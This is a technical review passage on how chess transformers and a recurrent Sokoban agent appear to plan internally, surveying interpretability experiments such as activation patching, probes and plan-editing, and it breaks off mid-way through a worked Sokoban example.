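For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, a team at Google DeepMind took ten million games that people had played on Lichess. They gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single processor about 24 years.

The team then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict these estimates. A transformer splits its input into units called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately.

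The main models take a position and one legal move as input and predict the chance of winning after that move. A program runs the network on every legal move and plays the one with the best prediction, so each decision takes 20 to 30 runs. The program therefore always compares alternatives before choosing, but it looks only one move ahead. Any further look-ahead would have to happen inside the network.

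In a tournament among programs, models with 9, 136 and 270 million weights were rated 2,025, 2,259 and 2,299 Elo. They solved 88.9, 94.5 and 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, with every move required to be correct. Memorization cannot explain the puzzle results, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Stockfish, given 50 milliseconds per legal move, as it was for the training data, was rated 2,711 and solved 99.8 per cent. The rating gap implies that the largest model would score about 9 per cent of the points against it.

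The largest model reached a rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. The paper calls this grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) prefer "master" in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, because online ratings are well above those from in-person tournaments and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

The model also depends on familiar starting positions. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), its play drops towards amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row.

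The model also does not carry a plan from one move to the next. In a completely won position, several moves may have predicted win chances close to 100 per cent, so the program can switch between different ways of winning and never finish the game. To prevent this, the team let Stockfish choose among the top five moves in such positions.

### One run or twenty

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. It normally searches, but like AlphaZero's, its network can also play without search, either by using its policy or by comparing the values it assigns to the positions after each legal move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) tested both methods on a Leela-style transformer, and *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested them on an improved design. Both studies assumed 20 legal moves per position.

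| Network and method | Runs per move | Operations per move | Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 network, policy | 1 | 12.8 billion | 2,347 | 93.5% |
| 2024 network, value | 20 | 256 billion | 2,385 | 97.6% |
| 2026 network, policy | 1 | 7.6 billion | 2,374 | 93.5% |
| 2026 network, value | 20 | 152 billion | 2,466 | 97.2% |
| 270-million-weight model trained on Stockfish | 20 | 427 billion | 2,299 | 94.2% |

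Using only its policy, the 2024 network achieved a higher rating than the Stockfish-trained model with a thirty-third of the arithmetic. Most of the saving comes from running once per move instead of 20 times, and the rest from each run taking about three fifths as much arithmetic. The network learned from 500 million games in which an earlier network searched 600 nodes per move, so its single run draws on a great deal of search done for training.

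Comparing the positions after each possible move takes 20 times as much computing, or 4.3 doublings. It added 38 Elo to the 2024 network and 92 to the 2026 one, or about 9 and 21 Elo per doubling. Even at the upper end of the margins of error, both gains are smaller than the 50 or more Elo per doubling that tree search adds in chess. The comparison helped much more with puzzles, where the 2024 network's failure rate fell from 6.5 to 2.4 per cent.

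### Training a network to play without search

Leela's policy learns to predict how a search will divide its visits among moves, which is not quite the same as choosing the best move without search. Its training positions also come from games played with search, and a network playing without search reaches different positions. Miłosz and colleagues therefore trained a released Leela network for another 2,000 steps on games it played against itself without search, rewarding it based on the results. A penalty kept it from abandoning moves that the original network rated highly.

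This raised accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9 per cent to between 94.7 and 94.9, depending on how the program sampled its moves in training. Playing strength rose by 12 to 17 Elo, with a margin of error of 8. Part of that gain is probably luck, because these settings were the best of many.

The extra training mostly promoted moves that the original network already ranked near the top. In 71 per cent of the positions where the original network chose the wrong move, it had ranked the right one second. The extra training never corrected the choice in a position where the original network gave the right move a probability below 5 per cent.

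Miłosz and colleagues also trained a version directly on puzzle solutions. It solved 96.8 per cent of the puzzles but lost 258 Elo in actual play. Puzzle results are therefore a poor guide to overall strength. This matters for research on look-ahead, nearly all of which uses puzzles.

### Layers as a fixed amount of thinking

Each layer in a transformer works on the output of the layer before it, so developers fix the amount of sequential computation when they choose the number of layers. A network with 15 layers can carry out at most 15 sequential rounds of computation, and it uses all 15 whether the best move is an obvious recapture or the start of a checkmate five moves deep. Running some layers again would not simply extend the calculation, because each layer has its own weights, which training has fitted to a particular place in the stack.

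If a network performs successive steps of a search in successive layers, a deeper network could search further. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* tested small models of different depths with the same total number of weights. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7 per cent with 2 layers, 40.5 with 4, 79.5 with 8, 81.3 with 16 and 79.5 with 32. Depth clearly helped up to a point, but accuracy levelled off after 8 layers. This could be because further steps were of no use, or because the networks did not learn to use them.

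A fixed number of steps should limit a network most when the solution is long. The Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved 99.9 per cent of mates in one, 98.8 of mates in two, 92.6 of mates in three, 77.2 of mates in four and 58.0 of mates in five. Longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, but the first move also gets harder to find. After a correct first move, a mate in five becomes a mate in four. If that remaining puzzle is about as hard as other mates in four, the network finds the first move of a mate in five about 75 per cent of the time (58.0/77.2). The same calculation gives 83 per cent for mates in four, 94 for mates in three and 99 for mates in two. This pattern fits a limit on sequential computation, but it would also appear if the network relied on recognising familiar positions and those in long mates were harder to recognise.

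A chess network that chooses a move in one pass can rely more on its later layers without doing more computation. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied an eight-layer network that predicts how a person of a given rating would play. Litman removed each attention head in turn and measured how much the score of a particular move changed. When the rating given to the network rose from 700 to 2,500, the average depth of the heads that mattered for knight forks (attacks on two pieces at once) increased by 0.88 layers, while the total arithmetic stayed the same.

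But a weaker form of the same shift occurred for blunders, and the shift was no larger for mates in three than for mates in one. The depth at which a network does its computation therefore does not measure how many moves ahead it looks.

### Finding a future move inside the network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked directly for information about future moves in a network's activations. They studied an older Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, using only its policy. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the activations for a particular square. The network computes a move's final score only from the activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store information about later moves on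 the squares those moves involve.

The researchers began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles in which the winning line has at least three steps: a first move, the opponent's reply and a follow-up. In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They removed every puzzle that a weaker Leela network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also removed puzzles that the main network failed, because it might have been following a different line. This left 22,500 puzzles, in which sacrifices are strongly overrepresented.

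Their main technique, *activation patching*, shows which activations the network's choice depends on. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position, for instance by adding or removing a piece. They chose alterations that greatly changed the main network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network, so the difference should involve more than simple patterns. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the correct first move became much less likely, that square had held information the network needed.

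They measured the effect in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct move. In the early layers, the altered square mattered most, because the two positions differ only there. In the middle layers, the landing square of the follow-up became important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. When that square, the altered square and the landing square of the first move were excluded, the most sensitive remaining square in each puzzle gave an average reduction of only 0.55. In the last layers, the landing square of the first move mattered most.

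So information about the follow-up seems to travel back to the first move. Jenner and colleagues found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries it. They zeroed the one number that controls how much information this head passes from the follow-up's landing square to the first move's landing square. In over a tenth of the puzzles, this one change lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 numbers together had a much smaller effect.

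Other heads link squares that a particular piece could move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the piece making the follow-up move from passing on information from that move's landing square. The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. The network's first move therefore seems to depend partly on what the piece could do after its follow-up.

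Finally, they trained a probe to read the follow-up move from the activations. It was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, so the probe wasn't working out the answer by itself. The probe's success shows only that the information is present in the activations, but the interventions show that the network uses it.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead in a system with no adjustable thinking time. It applies to difficult tactical positions that the network solves, and gives little indication of how often the network looks ahead in ordinary play. It is also unclear why patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse.

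### Solutions that the last layers override

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, tested whether a solution that the same network reaches by look-ahead always determines its move. They read out a move after each layer by skipping the contributions of all later layers and passing that layer's activations to the part of the network that outputs moves.

The moves read out this way became stronger with depth. With layers numbered from 0 to 14, the rating was 609 after layer 0, 993 after layer 5 and 1,082 after layer 10. It then rose faster, to 1,356 after layer 12, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. Training never required the middle layers to produce a usable move, so some of the rise may reflect activations becoming easier for the output part to read, rather than the kind of improvement a program gets from more thinking time.

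The preferred move also changed between layers. In one mate in two, queen moves ranked highest in the readout at the start, then captures in the early layers, checks by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12, before the full network chose the winning knight sacrifice. The readout only ranks the moves at each layer, so it doesn't show that the network dropped a move because it predicted a bad result, as a player trying one idea after another might.

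Sometimes the network ranked the correct move first in a middle layer but no longer did so by the final layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases forgotten puzzles. They collected 8,648 of them using the filters of Jenner and colleagues, and required that the network find the rest of the solution once given the correct first move. In 87 per cent, the solution involved a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move.

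An early layer that favours captures and checks could find such a solution by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The follow-up's landing square again had an unusually large effect, and a probe could read the follow-up with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. They also cut the link in layer 12 in puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first just before the last layer. The right move lost first place in 30 per cent of these puzzles, so in at least those cases its lead depended on information about the follow-up.

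They suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they shifted the activations after layer 13 in a direction that made the network give less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The full network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On the general set of 10,000, it solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, raising its score from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. Shifts in random directions had much smaller effects.

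This supports their explanation but does not quite prove it, because the same shift also solved 34 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are often aggressive, so any change that favours aggressive moves would solve some puzzles. Leela's own training search provides more direct evidence that the last layer is at fault. When Sandmann and colleagues ran it on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93 per cent of its visits went to the correct move, so the network would have learned the solutions if these positions had come up in training.

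A failed puzzle is poor evidence that a network did not look ahead. A network can also solve a puzzle by recognising a pattern, so success does not prove that it looked ahead.

### Following one line or comparing several

Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. A network could recognise one promising sacrifice and follow it to checkmate without examining any other line.

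*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended earlier experiments to lines of up to seven moves, counting both sides, although the evidence of look-ahead to the seventh move was weak. Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which the network divided its probability about equally between two first moves. Patching the network's activations at the square where one line's follow-up move lands often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines, but acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

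The result shows that the later moves of both lines can affect the choice, but there may be a simpler explanation than the network comparing the two lines. The policy's probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the score of one move makes the others more likely, even if the network scores every move separately.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Leela network largely scores moves separately. The researchers broke the network's computation down into features, units that often respond to something recognisable, such as a square that a rook defends. They identified the 100 features with the most influence on each of the network's top two moves. On average, 7 per cent of the combined set influenced both moves. When the network scored one move far above the other, the figure was 1.6 per cent. Switching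 off a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than those for the other move.

A network that scores moves separately can still choose by comparing outcomes if its scores predict how each move will turn out. AlphaZero's tree search also evaluates positions one at a time, then uses those evaluations to compare moves. Leela's policy scores predict how a search would divide its visits, and they can conflict with the network's own predictions of the result. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the one after the move it chose. A program that ran the network on both positions would have preferred the correct move, but a single pass does not include that comparison. Leela's internal representation of a future move is therefore good evidence that it looks ahead, but does not by itself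 show that it chose between moves by comparing where they lead.

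## Sokoban: an agent given extra steps before it moves

A recurrent network can use extra computation steps before it moves, unlike a chess network that chooses its move in one pass. Some of the most detailed work on this uses agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target.

In most of this research, the grid is 10×10, with four boxes and four targets. The player moves one square at a time and pushes a box by walking into it, but cannot pull one. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Other mistakes are harder to see, as when a box reaches its target but blocks the only route to another. The player can then go on moving for dozens of steps with no chance of winning, so it helps to work out the consequences before the first push.

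*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) notes that Sokoban is also formally hard, because it is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, and no known method solves every level quickly as the grid grows.

### A network that repeats its layers

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, designed DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), the agent that most later studies use. An LSTM is a recurrent network whose gates control how much of its memory it keeps, overwrites and passes on. A ConvLSTM has a separate memory for each square of the grid and updates each one with the same weights, based on that square and its eight neighbours.

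A DRC stacks several of these layers and runs the whole stack several times before each move. The usual version, DRC(3,3), runs three layers three times, for nine updates in sequence. The network keeps its memory from one move to the next. Each update reaches only neighbouring squares, so detailed information spreads about one square per update, although the network also circulates a rough summary of the whole grid. Working out a long, winding route may therefore take more updates than fit into one move.

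Like AlphaZero, the agent outputs a policy and a value, but it learns them purely by trial and error. It earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The training algorithm makes a move more likely in similar positions if it leads to more reward than the value output predicted, and less likely if it leads to less. Researchers call this model-free reinforcement learning because the program isn't given a model of what each move does and has no part built to learn one. The program also has no search code, so any looking ahead is done with weights the agent learned from reward alone.

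Guez and colleagues used weaker agents to select levels of different difficulty. The medium levels are those that a DRC(1,1), with one layer run once per move, failed ten times in a row with its memory wiped after every move. The hard levels are 3,332 levels that a partly trained DRC(3,3) failed ten times.

After a billion steps of training, DRC(3,3) solved 99 per cent of ordinary levels. A large feed-forward network, which keeps no memory between moves, solved 96 per cent. The difference was much greater after 20 million steps, when the DRC solved 80 per cent and the feed-forward network 14 per cent.

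### Stacking, repeating and searching

Different arrangements of layers can give nine updates per move. Guez and colleagues compared DRC(3,3) with a single layer run nine times and with nine layers run once each. The single layer did worse, perhaps because it has only as many weights as DRC(1,1). The nine-layer version learned more slowly at first but ended up about as good. When trained on medium levels instead, it overtook DRC(3,3), solving 94 per cent of levels against 91.5 per cent after a billion steps.

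So the agent does not need to repeat its layers within a move. It still repeats them from one move to the next, and can continue a computation it began earlier. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*. They trained Sokoban agents that ran each layer only once per move, and divided a fixed amount of arithmetic per move between more layers in sequence and more units in parallel. Agents that kept their memory between moves stopped improving at two to four layers. Agents without memory scored lower and needed more layers, and with the largest budget they were still improving at 16 layers.

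A recurrent agent can thus spread its thinking over several moves, using the easy ones to prepare for the difficult ones. This works only if it makes no irreversible mistake in the meantime.

Guez and colleagues also compared the agent with an explicit search. The nine-layer DRC solved 80 per cent of the hard levels in less than 48 minutes. Levin tree search, guided by the policy of a DRC(1,1), solved 94 per cent but took 10 hours, more than twelve times as long. This suggests that what the DRC learned replaces a large part of a search on these levels, but not all of it. The comparison does not show how much search compute a given amount of training compute replaces, because the two programs used different networks and reached different scores.

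### Forcing the agent to wait

Guez and colleagues tested whether the agent can use extra time by making it wait at the start of each level. For up to ten steps, they replaced its chosen action with one that had no effect. The agent saw the same grid each time and updated its memory as usual, so ten steps gave a DRC(3,3) another 90 layer updates before its first real move.

Five trained networks played the same 5,000 medium levels. Extra steps before moving raised the share of levels solved by about 5 percentage points. A plain LSTM, which has memory but does not arrange it by board square, gained nothing, so extra passes through a recurrent network are not enough by themselves. However, the plain LSTM is a weak player and may have had no useful computation to continue.

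The choice of levels probably favours a gain. The medium levels are those that a similar network with one pass per move and no memory failed to solve, so more passes are likely to help on them. The result shows that the agent can benefit from extra time on these levels, but the average gain over all levels would be smaller, since the agent already solves 99 per cent of the ordinary ones.

Researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, later trained their own DRC(3,3) and made it public. It has 1.29 million weights and trained for 2 billion steps. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network solved 76.6 per cent of medium levels without waiting. Six thinking steps added 4.7 percentage points, a fifth of the levels it had failed. More steps brought no further gain, and beyond 16 the success rate fell slightly, possibly because the agent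 had never stood idle for so long in training.

For a rough comparison, the same network's success rate on medium levels rose from 70.4 to 76.6 per cent, or 6.2 points, between 1 billion and 2 billion steps of training. Six thinking steps therefore added about three quarters as much as the second half of the training run. On a level that takes 40 moves, they increase test-time compute by only 15 per cent. Adding more thinking steps does not help further, whereas more training might. The comparison is imprecise because the training algorithm makes smaller and smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, so a network halfway through is not the same as one from a finished run of half the length.

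### Which levels the extra steps rescue

The levels that the agent solved only with extra steps tended to have longer optimal solutions. The smaller DRC(1,1) also solved more levels with extra steps, but their optimal solutions did not get longer as thinking steps increased, so the extra steps seem to have helped it with a narrower range of problems.

Taufeeque and colleagues then examined how the agent played the levels that it failed without waiting but solved after six thinking steps. After waiting, it took longer to get the first three boxes onto targets. In one level, the agent that didn't wait started by pushing the wrong box and later trapped another while bringing a third to its target. After six thinking steps, it moved the boxes in an order that left room for all of them.

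This suggests that extra time makes the agent less likely to take a quick reward that ruins the level. But the pattern is partly due to how the researchers chose the levels. They kept only those where the agent failed when it played normally but not when it waited first, so hasty early pushes were bound to be common in its normal play. Across all levels, waiting hardly changed how long the agent took on average to place the first three boxes. Waiting can also make play worse. In another level, the agent solved the puzzle either way but took a longer route after waiting.

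If the agent used its extra steps for something like a conventional search, it should need more of them on levels where such a search has to examine more positions. The team tested this with A*, a standard algorithm that explores the most promising positions first, using each box's distance from its nearest target to judge positions. The number of positions A* expanded was almost unrelated to the number of thinking steps the agent needed.

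This result counts against the idea that the agent runs a slow version of A*. It is weak evidence about other kinds of search, because the number of positions a search examines depends heavily on its rule for judging which are promising. A level that is hard for a search using a simple distance rule may be easy for a network that has learned to recognise blocked routes. The measure of thinking time is also coarse, because most of the benefit comes within six steps.

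The researchers also adapted the network to play on larger grids and tried up to 128 thinking steps. In most collections of levels, two to four steps helped a little and more did not. The agent solved one level with up to 16 steps but failed with 32 or more, and it needed all 128 to solve another. These cases are too few to show a trend, but they show that the right number of steps varies greatly between levels.

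### How the benefit changes during training

The agent learns to use extra time early in training. In the FAR.AI replication, the benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps, or 3.5 per cent of the run. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found that it also appeared early in a DRC they trained separately on 8×8 grids. They saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million and gave each copy five thinking steps on 1,000 medium levels. The copies benefited reliably only once probes could read the agent's future moves well from its memory.

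Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, report that later in training the benefit of the extra steps slowly faded on easier levels, including the medium set, but persisted on hard ones. They suggest that the agent gradually learned habits for the easier levels and no longer had to deliberate about them.

This would resemble AlphaZero's training, except that nothing in the DRC's training makes it copy its own deliberation, as AlphaZero's network is made to copy its search. The success rates show only that the agent came to solve more levels without waiting. It may have learned to recognise what to do, as Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest, or it may equally have learned to do the same deliberation in fewer updates and so finish before the first important push. Either way, extra steps would help less, and the benefit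 would last longest on hard levels. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to compare how the agent's internal computation unfolds on the same levels early and late in training.

Both explanations have the same implication for trading training compute for test-time compute. Further training replaced some of the benefit of waiting on medium levels, but it had not yet done so on hard levels after 2 billion steps of training.

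### Walking in circles

In all these experiments, the researchers give the agent the extra time, but the FAR.AI team noticed that it also sometimes delays on its own. Near the start of a level, it may walk around without pushing anything and return to where it was. The team calls this pacing and counts a cycle whenever the agent and all the boxes return to an earlier arrangement.

A cycle leaves the grid unchanged, but the agent updates its memory nine times at every step. If the agent benefits from those updates, it should walk in circles less often when it has already had time to compute. Six forced thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 per cent of the cycles that would have begun in the first five steps. At other points in a level, the researchers made the agent wait just before a cycle for as many steps as the cycle would have taken, and 82 per cent of the cycles disappeared.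 The grid looks the same after waiting as before, so the change must come from the agent's memory. For the smaller DRC(1,1), thinking steps removed only about 60 per cent of the early cycles, and the researchers suspect that more of its cycles are accidental.

In the replication, each step carried a penalty of 0.1 points, so pacing for six steps lost the agent 0.6 points. The training algorithm also discounted rewards by 3 per cent for each step of delay, so a six-step delay lowers the value of all later rewards by about 17 per cent (0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83). Solving a level earns 10 points plus those for the boxes, and six thinking steps raise the success rate on medium levels by only 4.7 percentage points. An agent that paced for six steps in every level would therefore lose more reward than it gained. Pacing can increase reward only if the agent does it mainly where extra computation helps much more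 than average, and Taufeeque and colleagues did observe pacing on harder levels.

The agent might also walk in circles because its computation has not yet settled on a course of action, so its preferred move keeps changing. Waiting would remove these cycles too, by letting the computation settle first. The circles would then be a side effect of unfinished computation, not a behaviour that training favoured as a way to gain time. Another result makes this less likely to be the full explanation. When the agent had an idle action with a smaller penalty than a move, it used that action instead of walking in circles. Training had apparently favoured the delay itself, and the agent used whichever form of delay carried the smallest penalty.

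*Looped Actor* (2026) describes an agent whose network varies its number of internal repeats with the situation, so it can compute for longer without using a move. A DRC makes a fixed number of passes per step, so it can get more passes before an irreversible push only by taking harmless steps first.

Pacing is stronger behavioural evidence than a gain from forced waiting, which shows that the agent can use extra computation when experimenters supply it. The agent paces without being made to, even though the delay counts against it. It does so mostly at the start of a level, where a mistake can still be avoided, and largely stops when it gets the time in another way. This pattern would be unexpected in a network that merely happened to improve with more passes, unless training had linked the delay to better results.

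The agent may not be using the extra time to compare possible moves. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) analyses agents that can take "thinking" actions, which change only their internal state. It concludes that training on reward can favour such actions when they lead to a better choice afterwards. This requires the agent to start with useful behaviours that the thinking actions can trigger. In principle, pacing could also switch the agent to a better routine without the agent predicting where any move would lead.

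Gradual refinement would also be enough to explain the delay. Suppose each pass made the agent's estimate of a good route slightly more accurate, as in the square-root method. Acting on a poor estimate could make the level unsolvable, so an agent trained on reward would have reason to wait until the estimate was good, even if it never formed and rejected an alternative. Bush and colleagues point out more generally that mechanisms other than planning could produce behaviour that looks like planning, so they then examined the agent's memory directly.

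## What happens inside the Sokoban agent during the extra steps

A DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square, so the agent could store a box's planned route on the squares that the route crosses. Bush and colleagues used probes to look for such routes. For every square, one probe predicted whether the next box to leave it would go up, down, left or right, or whether no box would leave it again. Another probe predicted how the agent would next step onto the square.

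The right answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after each game. They used 3,000 games to train the probes and 1,000 to test them. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for its own square and had 160 adjustable weights, far too few to compute a route by itself. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the board instead, giving it only the contents of its square.

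Most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most cases of an answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. Averaged over the five answers, the box probe scored about 0.93 in the agent's second layer and the board-only probe scored 0.25. When both probes were also given the eight neighbouring squares, the scores were 0.95 and 0.52. The extra squares barely helped the box probe, so the agent seems to keep the information about each square at that square.

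The agent's plan is more like a map of arrows than a numbered list of moves. Each arrow points to the next square on a route, which gives the order of squares within that route, but the arrows do not show which box the agent will move first. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict the agent's exact action one to ten steps ahead from a layer's entire memory. These probes had 64 times as many weights but did only a little better than their board-only baseline.

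### How the plan changes while the agent waits

Bush and colleagues then made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. They read out the arrows after every pass and compared them with what the agent later did. The arrows became steadily more accurate in all three layers. In their 2024 study of the FAR.AI network, Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the planned routes grew longer.

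Accuracy here means agreement with the agent's own later moves, so it would also rise if the agent were settling on a bad route. But the agent solves more levels after waiting, so the routes it settles on must be better on average.

Taufeeque and colleagues also read the plan while the agent walked in circles on hard levels. The box probe's F1 score was 51 per cent at the start of a circle, compared with 68 per cent at the same point in other games. It then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, versus 0.60 outside circles. This fits the idea that the agent walks in circles when its plan is unfinished, though a worse plan also has more room to improve.

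Bush and colleagues found a similar connection in copies of the agent saved early in training. Copies with more readable plans gained more from thinking steps, as did copies whose plans improved more during those steps. But many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation cannot show that the agent solves more levels because of the plan. The researchers had to change the plan to test that.

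### Writing a different plan into memory

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long path for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing a box. Each set had 25 designs in eight orientations. The agent normally took the shorter option. To make it take the longer one, the researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level the long way. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes with random weights.

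| Layer changed | Agent's path | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

So the agent acts on the arrows. The control rates were high in places and varied greatly between random probes, presumably because many kinds of disturbance can spoil the short route. When the interventions did not suppress the short route at every step, they worked less often, especially for the agent's own path.

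Another experiment showed that a single piece of the plan could replace the extra thinking steps. It used 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. If the agent pushes the first box straight onto its target, it blocks the corridor and loses. The agent failed every level without thinking steps but solved the vast majority with them. Bush and colleagues then gave it no extra steps and instead wrote one arrow into its memory, representing the agent stepping into the corridor. This was highly successful in the second layer, where it let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

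### A harder test, and no value for each plan

These levels were all handmade and offered few choices. Taufeeque and colleagues used standard hard levels, where short-sighted play fails. Their box probe predicted moves 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. They then tried to redirect boxes at about 24,000 points by changing the stored direction, and the agent's behaviour changed as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases. Changing the agent's own planned direction worked in only 7.1 per cent of cases.

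The agent seemed to resist directions that would obviously trap a box, so the researchers also tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without such a trap. This best-case figure was 82.5 per cent. But three independent attempts that each succeed 49.3 per cent of the time would succeed at least once in 87 per cent of cases (1 − 0.507³). The 82.5 per cent may therefore reflect only the extra attempts, and does not show that traps caused most of the failures. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest another cause: they changed only one square, so the rest of the memory still held the old plan.

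The researchers also looked for a value attached to each plan. The agent outputs one value estimate for its whole situation, but if it compared complete plans, it might also hold an estimate for each. A probe applied to a whole layer explained 97.7 to 99.7 per cent of the variation in the agent's overall value. Probes applied to single squares explained 41 to 79 per cent, and the researchers found no pattern in their outputs that matched different plans. An average over all squares worked nearly as well as the whole layer, so the agent may estimate its reward roughly by counting the squares it still has to cross.

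This failure is only weak evidence that such values don't exist. The probes had learned to predict the overall value, and they couldn't be trained on the values of rejected plans because nobody knows what values the agent would give them. The agent could also store these values in a form that a linear probe would miss.

### How routes grow, shrink and compete

In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could read the plan without probes. The 32 numbers per square form 32 maps of the board, called channels, in each layer, or 96 in all. Many have a simple meaning, such as one that is high on squares from which a box will go right. The team identified 59 *path channels*, which hold the planned movements of boxes and the agent.

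Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the agent's success rate on medium levels by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent, and to a random 37 of the path channels by 41.3 per cent. So the path channels matter much more, and not only because there are more of them.

The weights between these channels show how the network builds a plan. Some weights place the first arrows beside boxes and targets. Others copy each arrow to the next square, so routes grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

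Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The weights that extend a route also carry these negative values back along it, so a blocked route disappears starting from the blocked end. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, an earlier FAR.AI study, describes a network that solved mazes in a related way. Channels for different directions also inhibit each other at the same square, so the strongest direction suppresses the rest.

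Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two parts by interfering with them. In a level with two equally good routes, one normally suppressed the other within two steps. When they removed the inhibiting weights, both routes stayed active. In a 20×20 level, the agent extended its planned route into a wall, then backtracked and found another way. When they made the negative values at the wall positive, the plan went through the wall.

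They repeated this second test in 512 levels, at places where an arrow had suddenly weakened beside a negative value. Making that value positive kept the arrow from weakening in 85.1 per cent of cases in channels for moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead, but in only 48.9 per cent in channels for nearer moves, probably because negative values there also help directions compete.

The team found the same main parts in four more networks trained from different random starting points, although the inhibition was less clear in some. In the main network, the inhibition had formed after 19 million training steps, less than 1 per cent of the run. This fits the finding that the benefit from waiting appears early in training.

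### A small level worked by hand

An invented level shows how these parts work together. The letter b marks a box, t a target, # a wall and a dot an empty square.

```
     A  B  C  D  E
1    .  .  .  .  .
2    .  b  .  .  .
3    #  .  #  #  .
4    #  .  #  #  .
5    #  #  #  #  t
```

The agent starts on A1. The solution is to push the box right three times, to E2, and then down three times. Pushing it down from B2 loses the level, because the agent can never get below the box to push it back out.

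In a simplified version, each route grows by one arrow per pass, a blocked route loses one per pass, and a route becomes stronger when it joins one coming from the target. The real network uses graded values and runs these processes at the same time in several layers, but the order of events is similar.

| Pass | Arrows right from the box | Arrows down from the box | Arrows down to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
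| 1 | B2 | B2 | E4 |
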